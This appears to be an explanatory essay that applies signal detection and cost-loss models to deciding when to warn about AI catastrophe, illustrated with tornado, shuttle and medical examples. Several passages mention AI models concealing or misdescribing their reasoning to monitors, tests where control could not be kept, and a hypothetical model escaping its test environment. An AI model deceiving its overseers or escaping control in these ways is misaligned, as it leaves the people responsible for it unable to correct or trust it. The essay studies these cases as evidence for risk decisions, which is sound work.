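# Setting a threshold for warning of AI catastrophe: signal-detection and expected-cost models

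## The decision to warn and its four outcomes

A warning threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a person or organization warns. A weather office that watches for tornadoes has one, and so does a researcher at an AI company who sees signs that a new system could kill a great many people, even if neither has written the figure down. Two bodies of theory treat choosing that figure as a calculation. Signal detection theory describes how well the evidence separates real dangers from harmless situations. Expected-cost models weigh the harm of a needless alarm against the harm of failing to warn of a real danger.

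A researcher is testing a model that her company has not released. In some runs, the model conceals how it reached its answer or gives its human monitors a misleading explanation. This could be an early sign of a system that nobody can control, or it could be a quirk of the test. She can warn someone or keep quiet and go on testing.

The researcher is invented, but her test results are close to what AI employees have described. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI power and human control widening dangerously fast. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described internal models that hid or misdescribed their reasoning, and tests in which control was difficult or at times impossible to keep.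 OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage. Outsiders cannot tell from such a report whether the employees are right.

The researcher has two options and the danger is either real or not, which gives four outcomes:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| She warns | Hit | False alarm |
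| She stays silent | Missed warning | Correct silence |

A *false alarm* is a warning after which the event does not occur within the stated period. A *missed warning* is an event that came with no warning, or with one too late to act on. The *lead time* is the time between a warning and the event. If she warns, and the company then repairs the fault and no disaster follows, her warning is recorded as a false alarm. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, observed that timely action rarely leaves a visible incident behind, so people often do not know when they have succeeded, though they know when they have failed.

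### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Two rates describe a warner's performance over many such decisions. The *hit rate* is the share of real dangers she warns of. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless situations in which she warns.

An invented example shows how the hit rate and the false-alarm rate move together. Suppose the researcher can reduce her test results to one score, which is higher when the results look worse. Scores average 0 for harmless models and 1 for dangerous ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If she warns whenever the score exceeds 0.5, she will warn of 69% of the dangerous models and 31% of the harmless ones. If she decides that is too many false alarms and raises the cut-off to 1.5, the false-alarm rate drops to 7%, but the hit rate drops to 31%, so she misses more than two-thirds of the dangerous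 models. Because the two groups' scores overlap, raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms also means missing more dangerous models.

Better evidence can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from real cases and from harmless ones, measured in standard deviations; in the example it is 1. If a better test doubled it to 2, a threshold halfway between the two averages would give a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, both better than the weaker test achieves at its own halfway threshold. An *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The warner needs better evidence to reach a higher curve, because changing the threshold only moves her along the one she has.

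A cut-off on a test score corresponds to a threshold in probability. The two are connected by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. With the weaker test, a score of 1.5 is about 2.7 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. Combining that ratio with how common dangerous models are gives the probability that this model is dangerous, which she compares with her warning threshold.

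People differ in which error they would rather risk. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's observation that forecasters of rare and severe events usually forecast more of them than occur, because most people think a miss is worse than a false alarm. Scientists often worry more about false alarms. Lab Manager's *Are climate scientists being too cautious* reports the argument that researchers who link extreme weather to climate change have guarded mainly against false alarms and mostly ignored the share of real events they miss. An AI researcher may well have been trained to guard against false alarms but need to guard against misses in her job.

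### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

A set of forecasts from 1884 shows how much turns on the choice of measure. That spring Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives his results for the first three months:

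| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55%. He gave false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. But he gave 100 warnings in total, so his *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that turn out false, was 72%.

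The gap between 2.6% and 72% arises because tornadoes are rare. Their *base rate*, the probability of the danger before the new evidence is counted, was a little under 2%. With so many quiet days, a forecaster who wrongly warns on only a small share of them still issues many false warnings. The AI researcher would have the same problem, even with her better test. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models are dangerous. Among 1,000 models, she would warn of 42 of the 50 dangerous ones and about 151 of the 950 harmless ones, so 78% of her warnings would be false. That wouldn't make her test worthless, but she would be wrong to infer from her false-alarm rate of 16% that any given warning had an 84% chance of being right.

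Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time without warning anyone. Ebert and Milne reprint a letter to *Science* from August 1884 that made this complaint. They also show that Finley had real skill, since he got about 15 times as many tornado forecasts right as expected by chance. A researcher who never warns of an AI catastrophe will likewise have an almost perfect record until one happens.

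Published work often confuses the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of US tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about one warning in four came true. Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), acknowledged that this figure was the ratio. It also reported a survey of American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007, in which 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It therefore helps to check what total a percentage of false alarms is a share of.

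### Where the two models come from

Signal detection theory grew out of radar. Early radar operators watched for dots on a screen, and a dot could have many causes, as Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) formulated the problem mathematically in *The theory of signal detectability*. In their formulation, an observer receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Spike Tanner applied the idea to the human senses. David Green and John Swets developed it into a general theory of perception, which they set out in a 1966 book, and Swets later helped bring it into medical diagnosis.

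The cost-loss model comes from weather forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 work by Ångström. Someone who faces possible ice on the road can pay a fixed cost for protection, or do nothing and suffer a larger loss if the ice comes. The *cost-loss ratio* is the cost of acting on a warning divided by the loss that acting would prevent. The model's rule is to act when the probability of the event exceeds one's own ratio. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for winter road-gritting. J. C. Thompson applied this reasoning in 1952 to the shortcomings of yes-or-no forecasts, which suit some users and fail others. In 1966 Murphy connected the model to a standard score for probability forecasts. The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often the events occur.

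In the cost-loss model, the same person reads the forecast and takes the action. A warner usually depends on other people to act, so her calculation also needs the *compliance rate*, the probability that the audience acts on a warning. Paté-Cornell's *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986) combines models of the signals, of how people respond given their memory of earlier alerts, and of the consequences in one method. Her later paper uses the example of a household smoke alarm. People switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, while one that is not sensitive enough sounds only after the fire has spread too far. She concluded that balancing these two errors requires a value judgment.

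### Event, period, audience and action

A threshold such as 5% is meaningless until the warner decides what the 5% refers to. Emergency managers have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have. In *Warning Triggers in Environmental Hazards*, Cova, Dennison and colleagues (2017) ask who should take protective action, what the best action is, and when it should start. They answer with triggers fixed in advance, such as warning a certain community to evacuate if a wildfire crosses a certain ridgeline. Cova told Insurance Journal that officials can choose the right time and the right action and still warn the wrong group. An AI company could set the same kind of trigger. For example, if a model gets out of its test environment, the safety team would tell a named regulator that day and ask it to stop the release.

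The choice of period alone can determine whether a warning is due. A report that Paté-Cornell gave NASA in December 1990 put the risk of losing a space shuttle and its crew through failure of the heat-resistant tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. If that risk stayed constant, the risk over a hundred flights would be roughly 9.5%. An engineer with a warning threshold of 5% would therefore warn about the next hundred flights but not about the next flight alone, even though the evidence is the same.

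The outcome also depended on who received the warning and what they did about it. NASA raised the technicians' wages, and staff at Kennedy Space Center used Paté-Cornell's map of the most critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. Managers at Johnson Space Center, who set the maintenance procedures, decided that the study did not justify changing them. NASA developed no effective test for weak tile bonds and gave astronauts no means of repairing the heat shield in orbit. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, after debris had struck its left wing at launch, and the next day NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own. But it is debatable whether the report was a hit, because she had not examined the carbon panels on the edge of the left wing, where the debris seems to have struck first. She warned of the event if it is defined as "loss of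 a shuttle through damage to its heat shield", but the answer is less clear if it is defined as "loss through failure of the tiles".

Public warnings about AI often leave out one or more of these items. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said that the median AI researcher in one survey saw roughly a 10% chance of AI killing everyone if its development continues. The statement includes an event and a condition but no date, so it could never turn out to be a false alarm. On the same page, the AI scientist Yann LeCun called fears of an AI takeover overblown and named centralized control of AI as the biggest danger. He and Scher disagree about which event deserves the warning and how probable it is.

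The former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner was more specific, giving a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to the tabloid RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a "swarm" of AI-driven bots could take over the internet in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. His warning included an event and a shorter period, but no probability. The same article mentions an AI safety bill proposed by Anthropic that applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Those figures define an event that people can later check, whatever their merits for a law.

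Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, took his warning to the New York City Council in October 2026, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). City lawmakers can hold hearings and draw attention, but they have far less power over a model's release than the company or a national regulator. What counts as a mistake also depends on the action requested. The University of Utah's account of Cova's work describes a false positive as a recommendation stronger than the hazard turns out to warrant. By that measure, a call to shut down a laboratory can be a false alarm when a call for more testing would have been right.

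### A warning threshold is not a limit on tolerable risk

Regulators in many industries set limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

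When the estimated risk exceeds such a limit, the operator must add safety measures or stop, and whoever sets the limit must weigh the benefits of the activity and the cost of making it safer. A warning threshold applies to the decision to speak, so it depends on the harm a false alarm would do and whether anyone would act on the warning. Suppose the researcher put the chance of an event that kills everyone at 1% a year. Each person's risk of death from it would then be a hundred times the upper UK nuclear limit, which is good reason to call the risk intolerable. If her threshold for a public alarm were 2% a year, she would still not raise one, though she might reasonably have a lower threshold for telling her managers.

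Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had defined limits in terms of what their models can do, but did not appear to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. A published risk limit would make the researcher's position easier, because she could warn that the company had exceeded it, and her colleagues could check that claim before any catastrophe.

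## Calculating the threshold from costs and probabilities

A person can set her warning threshold by comparing the average cost of warning with the average cost of staying silent. In the cost-loss model, C is the cost of acting on a warning, which people bear whether or not the danger is real, and L is the loss they suffer if the danger is real and nobody acts. Suppose for now that everybody acts on the warning and that acting prevents the whole loss.

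Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Silence costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it costs pL on average. A warning costs C in either case. She should therefore warn when C is less than pL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

*warn when p > C/L*

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and that a wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60/$600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

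The AI researcher can do the same calculation. Suppose that a false alarm about her model costs 20 units, that a catastrophe without a warning costs 1,000, and that 5% of models like hers are dangerous. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Her warning threshold is 20/1,000, or 2%. The base rate of 5% is above that, so she should warn unless her test results bring the probability of danger below 2%.

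Under this rule, a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units is as bad as a certain loss of 20. Someone who considers the gamble worse would warn at a lower probability. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) note in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that nearly all work in signal detection theory minimizes expected cost, though a few authors have developed versions for people with other attitudes to risk.

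### When acting prevents only part of the loss

Few warnings prevent the whole loss. Let e be the fraction of the loss that acting prevents. If the danger is real, people who heed the warning pay C and still suffer the remaining loss of (1 − e)L. Warning therefore costs C + p(1 − e)L on average, while silence still costs pL. The warning saves peL and costs C, which gives a more general rule:

*warn when p > C/(eL)*

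Ambühl (2008), in *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria*, reached an equivalent result for the Swiss weather service by adding a residual loss to the cost of a correctly predicted event.

In the running example, e is 1 and the threshold is 2%. If acting on the researcher's warning would prevent only a tenth of the loss, e is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 20/100, or 20%. She now needs a probability ten times as high to justify a warning, even though the potential loss and the strength of her evidence are unchanged. If e falls to 0.02, acting prevents 20 units of loss and costs 20 units, so the threshold reaches 100%. If e is any lower, a warning is not justified even when catastrophe is certain.

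The threshold depends on how much harm a warning could prevent, as well as on the size of the catastrophe. A researcher who thinks that an AI system could kill millions still has to ask what her audience could do about it. If the company has not yet released the model, a delay might prevent nearly all of the harm. But once outsiders have copied the model, warning the company might prevent very little, and she would do better to look for another audience or action than to lower her threshold.

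### The rule as a test of the evidence

Signal detection theory starts from the evidence and asks how strong it must be. The costs of the four outcomes are the same as before:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| She warns | C + (1 − e)L | C |
| She stays silent | L | 0 |

The decision depends on the difference between the two rows. If the danger is not real, warning costs C more than silence, so the extra cost of a false alarm is C. If the danger is real, silence costs L and warning costs C + (1 − e)L, so the extra cost of a miss is eL − C. In the running example these are 20 and 980. The second is 980 rather than 1,000 because acting on a correct warning would also have cost 20.

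She should warn when the expected extra cost of silence is greater than the expected extra cost of speaking:

*p × (extra cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (extra cost of a false alarm)*

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the extra cost of a miss turns this into a condition on the odds:

*p/(1 − p) > (extra cost of a false alarm)/(extra cost of a miss)*

Bayes' rule supplies the last step. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, which are base rate/(1 − base rate), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this product in place of p/(1 − p) and moving the base rate to the other side gives:

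*warn when likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate)/base rate) × (extra cost of a false alarm/extra cost of a miss)*

The right-hand side is the critical likelihood ratio. Swets, Dawes and Monahan give an equivalent formula in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) and credit it to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

Substituting C and eL − C into the first of these conditions gives p(eL − C) > (1 − p)C, which expands to peL − pC > C − pC. Cancelling pC leaves peL > C, or p > C/(eL), which is the cost-loss rule. The two models therefore give the same threshold, one as a probability and the other as a strength of evidence.

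For the researcher, the odds against danger are 95 to 5, or 19, and the ratio of extra costs is 20/980. Multiplying them gives a critical likelihood ratio of about 0.39. A harmless model is about two and a half times as likely as a dangerous one to produce evidence with this ratio, which lowers her probability of danger from 5% to 2%. She should stay silent only if the evidence lowers it below 2%.

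Kaivanto and Steel's example of lead poisoning shows how partial protection raises the threshold. They use DeBaun and Sox's 1991 cost estimates, in US dollars per person tested. A missed case cost $6,159, but a correctly diagnosed one still cost $4,361, because treatment undid only part of the harm. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63. The extra costs were therefore $1,798 for a miss and $105 for a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 5.5%. If diagnosis had reduced the cost of a real case to the $168 of a false alarm, the threshold would have been about 1.7%. Kaivanto and Steel add that if a disease has no effective treatment, failing to diagnose it may do little harm, however severe the disease is.

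### Why a threshold doesn't travel well

The critical likelihood ratio depends heavily on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel work through a case in which only the base rate changes. In their tuberculosis example, the extra cost of a false positive is 1/400 of the extra cost of a miss, a ratio estimated for the United States in 1971. They apply it to every population for the sake of comparison, and assume a test with a d′ of 1:

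| Population | Base rate | Critical likelihood ratio | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 14% | 1.6% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 40% | 10% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 96% | 78% |

If doctors in Lusaka used the American threshold, they would miss most of the patients they would find with the Zambian one. Using the Zambian threshold in the United States would mean calling back 78% of healthy people.

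Swets and colleagues describe this kind of mistake in early HIV tests. According to them, manufacturers chose the tests' thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false positive can do much more harm in diagnosis than in screening, where it wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds also stayed the same for groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If the costs were equal across those groups, the critical likelihood ratio should have fallen from about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate to about 1 for the group with the highest.

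Letting individuals choose their own thresholds does not solve the problem either. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. It tested 121 technicians with ultrasound and 133 with a method that uses electric currents in the metal. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Swets and colleagues concluded that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds, though accuracy also varied a great deal between bases, so thresholds were not the only difference.

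Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, argued that decision analysis can help people choose a threshold that suits their situation and purpose. Safety teams at two AI companies might need different thresholds on the same test if dangerous models are more common at one company, or if its managers could do more about a warning.

### How the threshold performs

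To use the critical likelihood ratio, the researcher has to turn it back into a cut-off on her test score. For bell-curve scores like those in the earlier example, with harmless models averaging 0 and dangerous ones d′, a formula that Kaivanto and Steel give reduces to:

*cut-off = d′/2 + ln(critical likelihood ratio)/d′*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(0.39) is about −0.95. With the weaker test (d′ = 1), the cut-off is 0.5 − 0.95, or about −0.45. She should warn about any model that scores above that, including one with the average score for a harmless model. Her hit rate is about 93% and her false-alarm rate about 67%. With the better test (d′ = 2), the cut-off is about 0.53. The hit rate is still about 93%, but the false-alarm rate falls to about 30%.

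The next table compares these policies with some others for 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. The totals use unrounded figures.

| Policy | Hits | Missed warnings | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 50 | 0 | none | 50,000 |
| d′ = 1, cut-off 1.5 | 15 | 35 | 63 | 80% | 36,200 |
| d′ = 1, cut-off 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 293 | 89% | 22,000 |
| d′ = 1, cut-off −0.45 | 46 | 4 | 639 | 93% | 17,400 |
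| Always warn | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 20,000 |
| d′ = 2, cut-off 0.53 | 46 | 4 | 284 | 86% | 10,100 |

With the weaker test, a cut-off of 0.5, halfway between the two averages, is worse at these costs than warning about every model without testing any. Even the best cut-off saves only 2,600 units compared with always warning, because a weak test gives her few good reasons to stay silent. The better test saves 9,900.

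The ROC curve shows why −0.45 is the best cut-off. The slope of the curve at any cut-off is the increase in the hit rate divided by the increase in the false-alarm rate when she lowers the cut-off slightly. Swets and colleagues point out that this slope equals the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. She should keep lowering the cut-off until the slope falls to 0.39, because beyond that point the extra false alarms cost more than the extra hits save. Ambühl shows the same solution graphically, as the point where a straight line of equal cost touches the ROC curve. He also points out the converse, that anyone who has fixed a threshold and believes it is the best one has implicitly chosen a cost-loss ratio.

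The same method can settle a choice between two thresholds without knowledge of the whole curve. Swets and colleagues describe a breast cancer test for which a threshold of 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. A threshold of 2% finds 95 but wrongly flags 50. Lowering the threshold adds 15 percentage points to the hit rate and 30 to the false-alarm rate, a slope of 0.5. With the base rate and costs of the running example, a doctor should choose the lower threshold, because 0.5 is above the critical ratio of 0.39. If the disease were rarer or a false alarm more harmful, the critical ratio could easily exceed 0.5, and the higher threshold would be better.

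### Why a correct policy can be wrong most of the times it warns

The researcher's best policy gives false-alarm ratios of about 93% with the weaker test and 86% with the better one. A false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 980 more than a hit, so one additional hit offsets the cost of 49 additional false alarms. At her cut-off with the better test, she gives about six false alarms for each hit. Somebody who looked only at how many of her warnings were false might wrongly conclude that she was careless or had set her threshold too low.

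The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this pattern the smoke-detector principle, after the household alarms that people tolerate even though burnt toast sets them off. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that natural selection has set the body's defences in the same way, which is why panic, pain and vomiting so often occur without real danger. In his example, a person hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the person should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he "could not at first believe" his calculations, which showed that false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger when a defence requires few resources.

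Nesse goes on to say that 99% of the responses in the lion example will be false alarms. That is true only of noises that are right at the 1% threshold. A louder or closer noise might mean a 30% chance of a lion, and the person will run from that too. The Roulston and Smith paper gives the general result for calibrated probabilities: the share of false alarms is the average of 1 − p over all the warnings given, and it is lower than 1 minus the threshold if some warnings rest on stronger evidence. The researcher's threshold of 2% thus sets a ceiling of 98%, and her actual ratios of 93% and 86% are below it. (Roulston and Smith use the name "false alarm rate" for this ratio.)

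Swets and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a company screens its employees for HIV when about 3 in 1,000 are infected. Even after someone tests positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive one, the probability of infection is only 13%, so about six in seven such people would be uninfected. Whether the company should run the programme depends not only on this ratio but also on what it tells people who test positive on both and what happens to them next.

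The smoke-detector principle does not excuse every false alarm, because a good policy and a useless one can both have a high false-alarm ratio. In the table, the policy of always warning ignores the evidence, yet its ratio of 95% is close to the 93% of the best policy with the weaker test. To tell a good policy from a useless one, an observer needs to know how many real dangers the warner caught and how many harmless cases she did not warn about.

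The principle also depends on a response that works and has a low cost. Nesse's earlier version, a "law" proposed in *What's Your Law?* (2004), compares the cost of a defence with the expected harm without it, summed over all possible harms. If the defence gives only partial protection, the harm that would happen anyway must be subtracted from that total. A person who runs from a lion but escapes only one time in ten should wait until the chance of a lion is 10%. A low threshold can also be impractical when the danger is rare. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing puts many lives at risk, which favours a low threshold, but Swets and colleagues warn that cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to ground an unworkable number of sound planes. Better inspection would reduce that number.

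### Capping false alarms without pricing the outcomes

Some people will refuse to assign a cost to a catastrophe, or will not trust any cost that others propose. They can still set a threshold with the method in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which looks for the test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false positives. Applied to warnings, the method is to set the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then choose the rule that gives the most hits within that limit. The best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but the false-alarm limit now determines where the cut-off lies.

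The method is practical because a company could check the false-alarm rate before any catastrophe has occurred, by testing the warning system on models it already knows to be harmless. It could also agree on a cap on that rate without first agreeing on the value of a human life. Swets and colleagues consider the method suitable when people can say, for example, that a false-alarm rate of 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable.

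Suppose the researcher's company caps the false-alarm rate at 5%, the level that many sciences use for statistical significance. Her cut-off becomes 1.64 on either test. The hit rate drops from 93% to about 26% with the weaker test and to about 64% with the better one. At the costs in the running example, the company would lose 38,200 units per 1,000 models with the weaker test, which is more than it would lose by warning about every model. The best policy with that test would lose 17,400. With the better test, the company would lose 19,700 under the cap and 10,100 under the best policy.

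The cap still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states it, and Kaivanto and Steel show how to recover that judgment. With a d′ of 2, a false-alarm rate of 5% is the best choice only if the critical likelihood ratio is 3.63. If 5% of models are dangerous, the odds against danger are 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by 3.63 shows that the company is treating a miss as only about five times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 49 times in the running example. The managers who chose the cap might be shocked by the figure of five or might defend it, but calculating it would let them debate the judgment explicitly.

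A cap also leaves out the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel argue that a false-positive rate of 5% or less can be right even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, when nearly all the hypotheses tested in a field are false. Some philosophers have argued that scientists should accept more than 5% false positives when a miss would be far worse, but Kaivanto and Steel consider that argument incomplete. They accept that nobody can calculate a separate threshold for every scientific study, and they treat the 5% convention as an approximation that each field has to justify.

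Someone who worries more about misses could instead set a minimum hit rate. If the researcher required a 95% hit rate for dangerous models, her false-alarm rate would be about 74% with the weaker test and 36% with the better one. This rule is much closer to the best policy in the running example, but only because a miss there causes such a large loss. It would be a poor choice if warnings prevented only a tenth of the loss.

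Swets and colleagues point out that people who cannot or will not estimate each cost separately can estimate the ratio between them. The researcher can decide how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed warning, without knowing that a false alarm costs 20 units and a miss an extra 980. If her answer is 49, her threshold is 1 in 50, or 2% again. If she can say only that the number is between 10 and 200, her threshold is between about 9% and 0.5%, and a probability of 20% would call for a warning anywhere in that range.

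## Estimating how strongly the evidence points to danger

A warning threshold helps only someone who can estimate the probability that the danger is real. Bayes' rule calculates that probability from the base rate and the likelihood ratio. When the evidence is a sign that is either present or absent, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Suppose only 1% of AI models are dangerous, instead of the 5% in the running example, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 990 of the harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 80/1,070, or about 7.5%. The calculation is shorter in odds. The initial odds of danger are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. Multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 99, which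 is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%.

The flag raises the probability more than sevenfold, to 7.5%. This is well above the researcher's threshold of 2%, so she should warn. If the test does not flag the model, the likelihood ratio is 20/90 and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

Fewer false alarms would strengthen the evidence more than extra hits would. If the test caught every dangerous model but still flagged 10% of harmless ones, a flagged model would have a 9.2% chance of being dangerous. If it still caught 80% but flagged only 1% of harmless models, the chance would be 45%. A researcher who sees her model conceal its reasoning should therefore find out how often harmless models do the same. If 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones do it, the likelihood ratio is only 2. However sinister the transcript looks, her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous would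 rise only from 5% to just under 10%.

### A laboratory trial that fits both hypotheses

One fear about AI is that it could help people without training to make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test part of that fear. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

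The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%). But a later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the models modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it.

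Bayes' rule shows how much the main result should change anyone's beliefs. The next table compares three possible effects with no effect. The calculation takes the nine successes as given and computes the probability that exactly four would be in the group with language models.

| If language models multiply the odds of success by | Likelihood ratio, compared with no effect | A probability of 50% becomes |
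|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.74 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 14% |

The result is decent evidence against a tripling of the odds, but it hardly distinguishes a modest benefit from none because too few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Other measurements slightly favoured a benefit. The group with language models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others.

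The trial is even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because helping beginners in a laboratory is only one step towards a disaster. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into one project. Suppose, for illustration, that language models double the odds of success in 60% of the situations that lead to catastrophe and in 30% of those that do not, and have no effect in the rest. The trial's result then has a likelihood ratio for catastrophe of about 0.8. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% before the trial would lower it to about 4%, and if her threshold for warning were 2%, she would still warn.

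The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, and they expect both the models and beginners' skill in using them to improve. A null result for models from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model that a company is testing now.

### Why the base rate is in dispute

When the evidence is this weak, the decision depends mostly on the base rate, and well-informed people disagree widely about it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events in the next year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert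 put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

These two figures are on opposite sides of the running example's 2% threshold. That threshold comes from invented costs, and someone who thought extinction far worse than 1,000 units would set a lower one. A person who starts from 3% should warn unless she finds evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 0.66, while a person who starts from 0.38% should warn only if she finds evidence with a ratio above about 5.35. If both give the evidence a ratio of 3, the first person's probability rises to 8.5% and the second's to 1.1%, so they still disagree about whether to warn even though they agree about the evidence.

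*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to change either side's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

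Near-term events may not settle the matter either. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions. If both camps give an event the same probability, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it cannot show which camp is right. The 22 participants therefore looked for questions that they disagreed on, that would be answered by 2030, and whose answers would change their minds.

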